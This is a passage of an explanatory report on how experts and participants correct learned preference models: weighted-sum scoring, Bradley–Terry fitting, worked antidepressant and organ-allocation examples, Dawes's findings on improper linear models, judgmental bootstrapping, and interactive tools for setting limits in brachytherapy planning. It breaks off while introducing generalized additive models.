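# Expert and participant correction of learned preference models: methods, evidence and design

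## What a learned preference model is and where people can correct it

A preference model is a formula, fitted to people's choices or comparisons, that gives each option a score for how strongly a person or group seems to prefer it. Researchers have built such formulas, or similar ones, to rank films, antidepressants and transplant candidates. Developers of large language models train "reward models" on the same principle, to score a chatbot's possible replies by how much human raters would like them. The numbers in the formula come from data that are often thin or ambiguous, so its scores can differ from what people want. A *correction* is a deliberate change a person makes to the model itself. It affects every later decision, so it matters who makes it, which part of the formula they change, and how to judge whether the result is an improvement.

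The usual formula is a weighted sum, and it has three ingredients. An *attribute* is a feature of an option that the model counts, such as the chance that a drug brings remission or the distance that a donated lung must travel. Attributes come in different units, so a *rating scale* turns each raw value into points. Larkin and White (2022), in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, a consultation paper on organ allocation in the United States, define it as a rule that assigns every possible value of the attribute to a number between 0 and 1. Their simplest case is a yes-or-no scale: a kidney candidate who meets the definition of medical urgency gets the full rating, and everyone else gets zero. The *weight* says how much one attribute counts against the others. In the transplant scheme it is the largest number of points that the attribute can earn. Multiply each rating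 by its weight, add up the products, and the result is the option's score:

S(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here v₁(a) is option a's rating on attribute 1 and w₁ is that attribute's weight. Unwanted attributes enter with a minus sign. A weight can only be interpreted together with its rating scale. If the modeller measures distance in hundreds of miles instead of miles, the weight has to be a hundred times larger to have the same effect. Someone who edits the weight without seeing the scale therefore cannot tell how large a change she is making.

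### Inferring weights from choices

*Elicitation* means asking people questions in order to infer their weights, often pairwise comparisons: this option or that one? The standard tool for turning the answers into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 with "playing strengths" for competitors in a tournament, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. The probability that someone chooses a over b is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

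P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(a) − S(b)))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An option that leads by one unit has a 73 percent chance of being chosen, rising to 88 percent for two units and 95 percent for three. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), a paper on decision aids that weigh several criteria, treats the size of the gap as the intensity of the preference. Adding ten to every score changes nothing because only the gap matters. Doubling every weight keeps the ranking the same but makes the predicted choices more lopsided. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently people choose, while their ratios show how much of one thing people would give up for another.

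*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses the version with attributes, in which the unknowns are the weights. For each pair of options, the model multiplies each weight by the difference between the options on that attribute, adds the products and applies the logistic function to get the probability of each choice. A computer fits the weights by starting from a guess and adjusting them to maximize the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the person's actual choices.

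### A worked example

The probabilities in this example come from *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study in which physicians used sliders to set weights of this sort. Emma, one of its fictional patients, is a middle-aged professional with moderate to severe depression who worries a good deal about sexual dysfunction and weight gain. The researchers used the pharmacological literature and expert consensus to write plausible probabilities for her on five drugs. The weights below are invented for this example and do not come from the study or from anyone's choices.

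We score each drug as its percentage chance of remission, minus 0.1 times the risk of weight gain, minus 0.1 times the risk of fatigue, minus w times the risk of sexual dysfunction. We then raise w and leave everything else unchanged.

| Drug | Remission % | Weight gain % | Sexual dysfunction % | Fatigue % | Score, w = 0.1 | Score, w = 0.3 | Score, w = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram | 42 | 3 | 17 | 6 | 39.40 | 36.00 | 24.10 |
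| Sertraline | 46 | 5 | 25 | 11 | **41.90** | 36.90 | 19.40 |
| Bupropion | 39 | 1.2 | 5 | 3 | 38.08 | 37.08 | **33.58** |
| Venlafaxine | 44 | 6.5 | 10 | 8 | 41.55 | **39.55** | 32.55 |
| Mirtazapine | 41 | 50 | 3 | 35 | 32.20 | 31.60 | 29.50 |

Sertraline ranks first when the weight w is 0.1, venlafaxine when it is 0.3 and bupropion when it is 1.0. Sertraline scores 44.4 − 25w, venlafaxine 42.55 − 10w and bupropion 38.58 − 5w. Setting the scores equal shows that venlafaxine overtakes sertraline at w = 1.85/15, or about 0.12, and bupropion overtakes venlafaxine at w = 3.97/5, or about 0.79. The weight could therefore grow sixfold, from 0.13 to 0.78, without changing the top drug, but an increase from 0.12 to 0.13 would change it from sertraline to venlafaxine.

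Fitting uses the same arithmetic to infer the weights from a person's choices. Suppose a physician prefers venlafaxine to sertraline for Emma. If her other weights are 0.1 and she never errs, her weight on sexual dysfunction must exceed 0.12. If she also prefers venlafaxine to bupropion, it must be below 0.79. People are not perfectly consistent, so the Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as uncertain evidence about the weights. If her weight on sexual dysfunction is 0.1, sertraline scores 0.35 points higher than venlafaxine. When one point of score equals one unit in the logistic function, the model gives only a 59 percent probability that she will choose sertraline.

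However, venlafaxine also has a lower rate of fatigue than sertraline, 8 percent against 11. If the weight on sexual dysfunction stays at 0.1 and the weight on fatigue rises above 0.22, venlafaxine wins again. The same choice fits both explanations, which can lead to different drugs for the next patient. Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose paper centres on this ambiguity, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. They remark that the student probably likes small classes and does not care that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet, but a standard fit cannot distinguish the two explanations. Their own system describes each option by 4,096 numbers from a language model, none of which has a recognisable name. Modellers commonly add a *prior*, a starting estimate that pulls the fitted weights towards it with a set strength. The prior then determines whatever the choices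 leave open, whether or not it is correct.

More data would not fix every fault. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences follow a single order, so it cannot represent someone who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Fang and colleagues point out that five options have ten pairwise probabilities, which the model has to match with four free parameters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the assumption fails, the fit converges on the nearest set of probabilities that a Bradley–Terry model can express, with more weight given to pairs that appear more often in the data. The scores then depend partly on which questions the designers asked, and a weight that looks odd to an expert may be a compromise that has no correct value.

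### Four places to step in

A person who dislikes a recommendation can change the list of attributes, the rating scale, the weights, or only the recommendation.

Moving w from 0.1 to 0.3 corrects a weight, which a slider makes easy. People pay less attention to the list of attributes, but an error there can do more damage. Removing weight gain from Emma's formula and setting w to 1.0 puts mirtazapine first, with 34.5 points to bupropion's 33.7, even though she has said that she minds gaining weight and, according to the table, has an even chance of doing so on mirtazapine. The list often depends on what data exist. Larkin and White report that a working group left tissue matching out of the planned pancreas score for lack of data but kept it for kidneys.

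A rating scale can be wrong even when the weights are right. Kleinerman and colleagues caution that a weighted sum assumes linear, independent trade-offs, whereas real clinical preferences may have thresholds. Suppose Emma minds only the part of the risk of sexual dysfunction above 10 percent. If the scale is changed to reflect this and all the weights stay the same, with w at 1.0, venlafaxine scores 42.55 and bupropion 38.58, which reverses their order. The network that runs organ allocation in the United States made this type of correction when it changed the points for blood type in the lung score by modifying the rating scale (OPTN, 2023).

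People who can change only the weights will probably use them to fix faults elsewhere in the model. Because weight gain is missing from the list, a physician could move mirtazapine out of first place by raising the weight on fatigue from 0.1 to 0.13. Emma would get a sensible drug, but the formula would then overstate how much she dislikes being tired, and that error would remain in every later case.

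An *override* is a person's rejection of one recommendation in one case. If the formula with w at 0.1 recommends sertraline and Emma's physician prescribes bupropion instead, the formula will still recommend sertraline for the next patient with the same numbers. Some systems do learn from overrides by fitting each rejection as one more choice, but the rejection does not include the physician's reason. She may think sexual dysfunction matters more than the formula's weight implies, or she may remember that Emma reacted badly to sertraline years ago. That reaction is not one of the formula's attributes and should not change any weight.

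### Who corrects, and whose preferences

Clinicians, policymakers, patients and other participants can all make these changes, but some are correcting a model of their own preferences and others a model of someone else's. In the experiments of Wojtowicz and colleagues, people edited what a model had inferred from their own choices. They have an obvious claim to know their own weights better than the model does, though they can be wrong about them too. A physician who sets weights for Emma is correcting a model of another person's preferences. If the weights are supposed to be Emma's, the physician's confidence in them is not evidence that they are right. The physicians in the pilot study set weights from scratch instead of correcting fitted ones, so the study is only indirect evidence about correcting learned weights.

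A preference model can also represent an institution. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) inferred weights from 6,466 rankings that the lung allocation rules had produced for adult donors in 2018. Those rules sorted candidates into 36 ordered classes, largely by distance from the donor hospital. The researchers fitted a rank-ordered logistic model, which extends pairwise comparison to whole lists. In the fitted model, 25 points on the lung allocation score, a 0-to-100 measure of medical priority, counted as much as being about 143 nautical miles closer to the donor hospital.

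Nobody had ever decided on that exchange rate. Under the actual rules, distance mattered only when candidates were in different zones, where it was decisive, and the fitted weight blends the two cases. For example, one candidate might be 200 nautical miles from the donor with a priority score of 50, and another 251 miles away with a score of 90, both with the donor's blood type. The rules put the nearer candidate first, because a zone ended at 250 miles. The fitted formula puts the sicker one first, by 2.851 to 1.608. Stewart and colleagues regard that reversal as a merit, and they warn that the weights they recovered may not be the ones policymakers intended. A committee that corrects such a model therefore has to decide whether the model should copy its past decisions faithfully or reflect what it now thinks is right.

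### Fidelity and outcomes

*Fidelity* is how well the model predicts the considered choices of the people it is meant to represent. Researchers usually measure it on *held-out choices*, which they don't use to fit the model. An edit improves fidelity if the model then predicts a larger share of these choices. The *outcome standard* is based instead on what happens to people afterwards, such as whether they survive or continue treatment. For example, HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, reported in *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type* that lung-alone transplants for candidates with blood type O rose 11.6 percent in the three months after the new rating scale took effect.

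The two standards can give different results. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined admissions to the psychology graduate programme at the University of Oregon, using applicants' test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges to predict how the faculty later rated them as students. A formula with weights inferred from the judges' own ratings of applicants correlated .25 with the later faculty ratings. When Dawes put the attributes on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation was .48.

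The switch to equal weights can be seen as a correction. It nearly doubles the formula's correlation with the later outcome, but it also makes the formula match the judges less closely, since the inferred weights were chosen to best fit their ratings. Equal weights predicted outcomes better than the judges' inferred weights in all five data sets that Dawes tabulated. However, these are reanalyses, and no expert corrected anything in them. The Oregon outcome is itself a matter of opinion, and the committee's own ratings, which correlated .19 with it, were comparable for only 23 of the 111 students.

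Dawes argues that people are good at picking attributes and at coding them so that more means better, but bad at combining them. He cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did, once a statistical model combined them. If that holds generally, an expert's changes to the attribute list and the rating scale deserve more trust, on the outcome standard, than her changes to the weights.

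It may not carry over to a case like Emma's. Dawes found that modest changes in the weights barely affect the outputs, but he added that this holds as long as the attributes do not correlate negatively with one another. In Emma's case they do, because the drug with the best chance of remission also has the highest risk of sexual dysfunction, so the weight decides which drug ranks first. Prediction is also only part of her problem. If follow-up records showed that patients abandon sertraline more often than the formula's designers expected, that would be a good reason to change the formula. But the records could not show how many points of remission Emma would give up to avoid sexual dysfunction. The main evidence for that is what she chooses after thinking about it.

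## Formal results on when changing a weight helps

Choices can fail to determine a weight even when the person choosing makes no mistakes. Dawes recounts an example from a study by Hammond and Adelman. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and the city's policymakers cared about three attributes: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not fire back), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. When ballistics experts rated the available bullets, the last two attributes were almost perfectly correlated, since both depend heavily on how far a bullet penetrates.

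Suppose that injury and harm to bystanders move together exactly. If two bullets differ by d in injury, they also differ by d in harm to bystanders, and together these attributes contribute w₁d + w₂d = (w₁ + w₂)d to the gap between their scores. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then fit the policymakers' choices as well as 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.9 and 0.1. This is *under-determination*, the ambiguity that also arose with the choice of venlafaxine for Emma. Here more choices among such bullets would not help, because they would determine only the sum of the two weights. A prior that pulls both weights equally towards zero would split that sum evenly.

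An expert can correct how the total weight is divided between injury and bystanders, which the choices can't determine, but she has to change both weights. Suppose the true weights are 0.2 for injury and 0.8 for bystanders, and the fit returned 0.5 for each. If she raises the bystander weight to its true value but leaves the injury weight at 0.5, the sum is 1.3. The model then overstates the two attributes by 30 percent relative to stopping effectiveness and predicts choices among ordinary bullets worse than before. Even if she also lowers the injury weight to 0.2, held-out choices from the same pool of bullets will show no improvement over the original fit, because both sets of weights predict them equally well. The benefit appears only with an unusual bullet, such as one that wounds severely but rarely passes through the body.

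### Blending an expert's value with a learned one

Usually the choices contain some information about a weight and the expert has some of her own. Should she replace the learned value with her estimate or only move it part of the way there?

Call the true weight w. The learned value is w + e, where the error e averages zero and has variance s². The expert's value is w + f, and the mean of f² is T, which equals her variance plus the square of her bias. Give her value a share k and the learned value the rest:

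blend = (1 − k)(w + e) + k(w + f) = w + (1 − k)e + kf

Now square the error and average it. If e and f are independent, the product term averages zero, which leaves

mean squared error = (1 − k)²s² + k²T = s² − 2ks² + k²(s² + T)

The learned weight alone has an error of s². The blend improves on it only if k²(s² + T) is smaller than 2ks², so the limit is

k < 2s² / (s² + T)

The error is smallest exactly halfway to that limit, at k = s²/(s² + T).

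For example, suppose s is 0.10 and the expert has a standard deviation of 0.08 and a bias of 0.12. Then s² = 0.0100 and T = 0.0064 + 0.0144 = 0.0208.

| Expert's share k | Mean squared error | Change from the learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | none |
| 0.32 (best) | 0.0068 | 32% lower |
| 0.50 | 0.0077 | 23% lower |
| 0.65 (limit) | 0.0100 | none |
| 1 (full replacement) | 0.0208 | 108% higher |

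The expert's estimates vary less than the learned weight, with a standard deviation of 0.08 against 0.10, but replacing the learned weight with hers still doubles the mean squared error because her estimates are biased. If she had no bias, the best share to give her estimate would be 0.61, and full replacement would cut the error by 36 percent. Consulting more experts reduces only the scatter. The average of ten experts who share the bias of 0.12 has T = 0.0150, which is still worse than the learned weight alone.

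The best share also falls as choices accumulate. Four times as many choices would roughly halve s, to 0.05. The limit would then drop to 0.21, and a share of 0.32, previously the best, would raise the error by a third. So a designer who keeps k fixed will eventually give the expert too much influence.

The derivation assumes that the learned weight is unbiased, but a missing attribute or a badly centred prior can easily bias it. The product term then stays in the formula. The expert's correction helps more than the formula without that term predicts if her bias and the learned weight's bias have opposite signs, and less if they have the same sign. The designer also needs to know T, which is hard to estimate because nobody observes the true weight. Asking the expert the same questions twice would reveal her scatter but not her bias.

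The expert's stated value is not independent of the learned weight if she has already seen that weight. Suppose her value moves halfway towards it. Her stated value then has a mean squared error of 0.0077, and a designer who treats it as independent will expect the best blend to have an error of 0.0044. The actual error is 0.0068, because her stated value includes half of the learned weight's error.

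She may instead exaggerate to move the blend towards her view. If she states a value twice as far from the learned weight as the one she believes, she doubles her effective share. Since the best share is half the limit, doubling it removes the whole gain. The simplest protection is to record her value before showing her the learned one.

### The flat maximum

A more accurate weight helps only if it changes decisions, and often it changes very few. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, gives an example with a single attribute. If the attribute correlates .71 with the outcome and both are standardized, the best weight is .71 and the mean squared error of prediction is .50. Misjudging the weight by .3, which is a large mistake, raises the error only to about .60. The added error is the square of the mistake, so small mistakes add very little. Dawes uses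 von Winterfeldt and Edwards's term *flat maximum* for the fact that accuracy hardly varies near the best weights.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, extended the argument to n uncorrelated attributes. He assumed the best weights were uniformly distributed between .25 and .75, replaced them all with .5, and concluded that the expected loss is less than n/96 of the outcome's variance. The integral in his proof mistakenly omits the density of the uniform distribution, which is 2 on an interval half a unit long, so the expected loss is n/48. For three attributes that is about 6 percent of the variance instead of 3, which is still a small loss for discarding the weights altogether.

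Equal weights can even predict new cases better than fitted weights, because they aren't estimated from data and so can't absorb the noise in a small sample. For ordinary regression, Dawes says fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per attribute to outperform equal ones. That threshold may not carry over exactly to pairwise choices, which are a different kind of data. But a model with ten attributes and forty choices has only four choices per attribute, so small differences in its fitted weights don't deserve much confidence.

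All this depends on Dawes's condition that the attributes do not correlate negatively. The formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y, with both attributes standardized, show how much this condition matters. Dawes points out that their scores correlate .80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If the attributes correlate r, the scores correlate (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). The last column below gives the resulting share of pairs that both formulas rank the same way, assuming normally distributed attributes.

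| Correlation between attributes | Correlation between scores | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | .99 | 95% |
| 0.5 | .93 | 88% |
| 0 | .80 | 80% |
| −0.5 | .50 | 67% |
| −0.8 | .00 | 50% |
| −0.9 | −.36 | 38% |

If an expert swaps the weights of two attributes, the ranking barely changes when the attributes have a strong positive correlation, but the new ranking is unrelated to the old one when the correlation is −0.8.

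Attributes usually conflict among serious contenders, as they did among the antidepressants for Emma. Removing every option that another option beats on all attributes leaves only options that trade one attribute against another. In Denver, only eight bullets remained when Dawes applied this test to stopping effectiveness and harm. Any sensible weights would have picked one of these eight, so rejecting the others didn't require careful weighting, but the choice among the eight depended entirely on the weights.

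The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three attributes equally. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, so the city council could see without any weights that it was an improvement. It is less clear whether it was the best of the eight bullets. Injury and threat to bystanders were nearly the same attribute, so equal weights counted harm about twice as heavily as stopping power.

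A wrong sign makes scores much less accurate, even when the attributes are fairly strongly positively correlated. If two uncorrelated attributes deserve equal weight, halving one weight still gives scores that correlate .95 with the correct ones, but reversing its sign reduces the correlation to zero. Sparse data can easily produce a reversed sign, and an expert who knows which direction is better can spot it quickly. Fixing it is probably the most valuable correction to a weight that she can make with little effort.

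### Models that outperform the judges they copy

An expert who disagrees with a model can change its weights once or reject its recommendations one at a time. Research on *judgmental bootstrapping* is relevant to that choice. In this method, a researcher fits a weighted sum to an expert's judgements on many cases, then uses the sum in place of the expert. A preference model fitted to an expert's choices is built in much the same way.

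Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 11-score profiles from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared the model and the psychologist against those diagnoses. The model did better than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. The average correlation with the diagnosis was .31 for the models and .28 for the psychologists. When he fitted the models to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 72 percent still did better than the psychologists they were fitted to.

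He explains the result with an equation from earlier work on judgement:

judge's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge, and G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it reflects any valid knowledge in the judge's departures from her own weights. The model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is G·Rₑ.

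For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was .68, Rₑ was .46, Rₛ was .77 and C was .08. The model's accuracy is .68 × .46 = .31. The psychologist loses about .07 of that by departing from the weighted sum and regains about .05 because some of the departures are sound. The model is therefore slightly more accurate. This fits Camerer's (1981) conclusion, in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

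Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found a wider gap in a larger collection of studies, covering 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. People's judgements correlated .55 with the outcome on average, while models of those judgements correlated an estimated .64. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that their calculation did not test the models on new cases, as a proper test would, so the gap may overstate the models' advantage. There is less evidence from working organisations, but Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, cites three studies in which the method improved companies' production decisions.

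Much of these models' improvement over the experts comes from consistency, and little from the experts' particular weights, because almost any weights with the right signs are good enough. Dawes believed in 1971 that the models distil an expert's wisdom, but he retracted this in his 1972 bulletin. An assistant had built 10,000 formulas for each data set, with weights that were random except for their signs. In the later table of five data sets, the random formulas beat the models of the judges in three. For first-year grades at the University of Illinois, judges from the same university achieved a correlation of .33, models of them .50, random weights .51 and equal weights .60.

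This favours correcting the weights when an objection is general. An expert who thinks the model undervalues some attribute, and adjusts for it case by case, will apply her view strongly on some days and forget it on others. A changed weight applies it every time, but any mistake in her view will affect everyone the model ranks from then on, rather than one person. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about an attribute, a model of them will reproduce it.

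Averaging people's judgements also removes inconsistency. When Goldberg pooled all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient, the pooled rating correlated .35 with the diagnosis, while a model of the pooled rating correlated only .33. But averaging requires every expert to judge every case.

The serious objection to bootstrapping is that the model leaves out what only the judge knows. Goldberg's design could not test this fully, because his psychologists saw only the scores that the models used. Dawes acknowledges the same restriction in the studies he reviews. A clinician who meets the patient may notice things that nobody has coded. Karelaia and Hogarth's data give the objection some support. Average C was .17 for experts and .03 for novices. It was .13 when judges had to find the information themselves and .03 when researchers gave it to them. The models' advantage was smaller for experts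 and for judges who found their own information, although it was still positive on average. A physician in a clinic is an expert who gathers her own information, so she has a better claim to override a model than most of the judges in this literature.

The experts in the bootstrapping studies made no corrections, and the studies nearly always measured accuracy against an outcome. If a model is meant to represent what a patient wants, a choice that departs from her fitted weights may reflect a lapse of attention or a preference that the formula cannot express. The bootstrapping studies don't help distinguish these.

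### Faults that no weight can repair

Changing the weights cannot make up for a missing attribute, such as a past bad reaction to a drug, because two patients with the same values for every listed attribute get the same ranking under any weights.

The form of the model can be just as limiting. Suppose two drugs differ only in sedation. The sedating drug suits a patient who cannot sleep but is a poor choice for one who drives for a living. Sedation needs a positive weight for the model to recommend the sedating drug to the first patient and a negative weight for it to recommend the other drug to the second, so no single weight works for both. The modeller needs either another attribute that combines sedation with the patient's circumstances or separate weights for separate groups.

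When no weight can reproduce a person's preference, changing the attribute's scale is sometimes enough. For example, if a person prefers a room that is neither hot nor cold, no weight on temperature will rank that room first. If temperature is replaced with distance from the ideal temperature, a negative weight will. Dawes recommends this recoding for attributes where preference has a single peak.

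The scale of the inputs can even determine whether the expert or the model appears more accurate. Dawes's 1979 article describes a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74 percent correctly and models of the officers classified 72 percent correctly, a rare case in which bootstrapping did worse than the experts. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had highly skewed distributions, so he rescaled them and refitted the models. In Libby's analysis 77 percent of the officers were more accurate than their models, but after the rescaling 72 percent of the models were more accurate than their officers.

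A model with the wrong form can still be accurate. Dawes reports a laboratory task in which people had to learn the values of ellipses. Each value was the sum of the pairwise products of size, eccentricity and greyness. An equally weighted sum of the three attributes still correlated .97 with the true values, because more of any attribute always meant a higher value. The wrong form does more damage when the direction of an effect depends on something else, as with the sedating drug. It can also do more damage near a threshold, where a small error in the score changes the decision.

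### When the designer and the official disagree

The results so far involve one set of true weights and one person trying to reach it. In public agencies, at least two people often have authority over the result: a designer who decides what the system should value and an official who applies its advice. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when the designer and the official disagree. Their motivating example is an employment service in which an algorithm recommends training for job seekers and a caseworker makes the final decision.

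If the caseworker can change any decision, the designer controls nothing. Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that the designer can choose the wrong algorithm even when the caseworker may change only a small share of decisions. For example, algorithm A might be right 82 percent of the time and algorithm B 80 percent, with caseworkers allowed to change 5 percent of decisions. If they can recognise B's errors but not A's, they raise B's accuracy to 85 percent, while A's stays at 82. A designer who tests the algorithms without caseworkers will pick A, although B would lead to more correct decisions once caseworkers are involved.

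Their experiments use the Boston housing data, a standard set of 506 records, to predict whether a home's value was above the median. The designer penalized decisions that depend on the proportion of Black residents, with a weight of 0.5, and on the property tax rate, with a weight of 0.25. The designer chose these weights by hand for social goals rather than learning them from choices. No real officials took part, and a second classifier with different weights stood in for the official.

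A wide range of other weights would have led to the same decisions in at least 99 percent of cases. This under-determination matters politically because an official who alters one decision in a hundred may in effect be applying noticeably different values without anyone recording a change to the weights.

In another experiment, the simulated official corrected randomly chosen decisions to match the recorded truth, as a knowledgeable caseworker might. More corrections improved the system on the outcome standard but moved the results further from the designer's social goals. Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute the shift away from those goals to bias in the data. The designer had deliberately accepted some inaccuracy to counter a pattern in the records.

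They also split the data into two populations, each with its own official. When the officials corrected decisions towards the recorded truth, accuracy on new data rose from .45 to .55, but the penalty for the first sensitive attribute worsened from 6.65 to 7.99. When each official instead pursued the designer's objective within her own population, one penalty fell and the other rose, because the designer had defined the goals for the whole population. The test set had only about 100 records, so these differences are weak evidence of how large the effects are. An accuracy near .50 is also no better than guessing when the two answers are about equally common.

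Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest inferring an official's values from her decisions and comparing them with the designer's. Their first experiment shows that this would be hard, because very different weights can produce almost identical decisions. An auditor would learn more from cases chosen so that the two sets of weights lead to different decisions, and from asking the official why she departed from the advice.

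## Methods for editing a model directly, tested in simulations and prototypes

When an official rejects a recommendation, others have to guess why. Several research groups have built tools that let people edit the model directly by moving a limit, redrawing a curve, changing a weight or typing a request. They tested these tools mostly on simulated users or with a few collaborators, so the results are better evidence that the tools work as designed than that experts' changes are right.

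### Setting limits

Chen, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, built a system for planning brachytherapy, which is radiotherapy from a source placed inside the body. In cervical cancer, clinicians try to give the tumour a high dose while sparing the bladder, the bowel and other organs. Few people could say offhand how much tumour coverage they would give up for a lower bladder dose, but clinicians know which doses are dangerous, and the system uses this kind of knowledge.

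For each objective, the clinician states a *hard bound* that no plan may break and a *soft bound* that serves as a target. In one example, tumour coverage must exceed 90 percent and should exceed 95. The bladder dose must stay below 601 centigray (cGy, a unit of absorbed radiation) and should stay below 513.

These bounds set the rating scale. A plan that breaks a hard bound is rated minus infinity, which rules it out. Otherwise, the rating rises in a straight line from 0 at the hard bound to 1 at the soft bound, then at a quarter of that rate until it levels off. Coverage of 92.5 percent is rated 0.5, and 97 percent is rated 1.1. If the clinician lowers the soft bound from 95 to 93 percent, the rating for 92.5 percent rises to 0.83. She does not set the weights; the software infers them. A plan's score depends mainly on its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal, so an excellent bladder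 dose cannot make up for poor coverage.

In each round, the software shows a few plans, none of which beats another on every objective, and the clinician moves one bound. The software treats the new position as a noisy report of the limit she really wants and takes a weighted average of it and its earlier estimate. The best weight for the new position is again s²/(s² + T), where s² is now the variance of the earlier estimate and T is the variance of the noise. If the earlier estimate was 95 and she moves the bound to 93, and both the estimate and the noise have a standard deviation of 2, the new estimate is 94.

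The software also infers weights from the move. It ranks the plans on the screen by how close they are to the new bound, and treats this ranking as if the clinician had given it. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, then gives the probability of that ranking under different weights. For example, weights A might score three plans 1, 0.5 and 0, in the inferred order, while weights B score them 0, 0.5 and 1. The ranking has a probability of 0.32 under A and 0.07 under B, so moving one bound multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4.5.

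To choose the next plans, the software samples many combinations of weights and bounds, favouring the plausible ones, and searches for the best plan under each. It then shows her a few of these plans, chosen so that for any weights she might have, at least one is close to the best of all the plans it found.

The ranking rule is the most questionable step. If the clinician raises the minimum coverage from 90 to 93 percent, the rule places a plan with 93.2 percent above one with 97 percent, on the assumption that she wants to examine trade-offs near the new limit. She may instead care more about coverage than the software had assumed. Simulation results became much worse when Chen and colleagues removed the ranking step, but that does not show that clinicians change a limit to examine trade-offs near it.

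Hard bounds also risk excluding an otherwise good plan that narrowly misses a limit, such as one with a bladder dose of 602 cGy. The system includes a check that loosens one hard bound slightly and searches for plans that do better than the current favourite on another objective. If it finds one, the clinician can reconsider the limit. This safeguard is useful for any model with cut-offs, because people cannot object to the exclusion of options they never saw.

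Chen and colleagues compared the method with pairwise comparisons and two forms of ranking. Their main measure is the score of the best option shown so far divided by the score of the best option available, so 1 is perfect. The simulated results below account for how long real users took per answer with each method. The last column shows those users' survey ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the user does | Simulated brachytherapy | Simulated truss design | Seconds per answer | Mental effort |
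|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a bound, with the check on hard bounds | .99 | .99 | 9.7 | 3.75 |
| Picks one of two options | .77 | .97 | 2.8 | 2.75 |
| Ranks all options | .80 | .92 | 11.5 | 2.25 |
| Ranks the top few | .79 | .96 | 16.7 | 3.00 |

Bounds did far better than the other methods for brachytherapy, but barely better than pairwise comparisons for designing a truss, a simple engineering structure. With ten trials per method, the standard errors for the other methods in brachytherapy were between .10 and .18.

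The simulated users also had an advantage when they moved bounds, because the simulator moved the bounds towards each user's ideal plan, with a little noise. In the pairwise condition, users revealed only which of two plans scored higher. The comparison shows how much information bounds can provide when users already know which plan they want.

People took part in two further tests. In one, 21 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose magazine cover images that traded realism against vivid colour. A written brief told them what balance to aim for, so they were not following their own taste. By the second round they had seen better images with bounds than with pairwise comparisons or full rankings, though both differences only just reached significance (adjusted p = 0.05). They rated bounds as more expressive than pairwise comparisons (4.25 against 3.20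 out of 5) but also more demanding.

In the other test, one expert planned treatment for three past patients and tried to match the plans that the hospital had approved. Chen and colleagues scored each plan relative to the approved one, giving six objectives equal weight. Plans made with bounds averaged 1.11, and those made with the other methods averaged 0.80 to 0.82. For one patient, the expert found a plan with 96.0 percent coverage and a bladder dose of 436.2 cGy, both better than the approved plan's 95.6 percent and 457.8 cGy. With pairwise comparisons, the expert struggled to improve on 89.0 percent and 556.3 cGy.

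Those differences are large, but they come from a single expert, and no patient received the new plans. Averaging the six objectives equally may not match how a clinician would weigh them. The test only partly fits this report's definition of correction, because the system learns limits and weights for one planning problem and does not carry them over to the next patient.

### Redrawing a curve

Limits give the user two points on each rating scale. A tool called GAM Changer lets her redraw the whole scale. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built it for *generalized additive models*, which add up one curve for each attribute:

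score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

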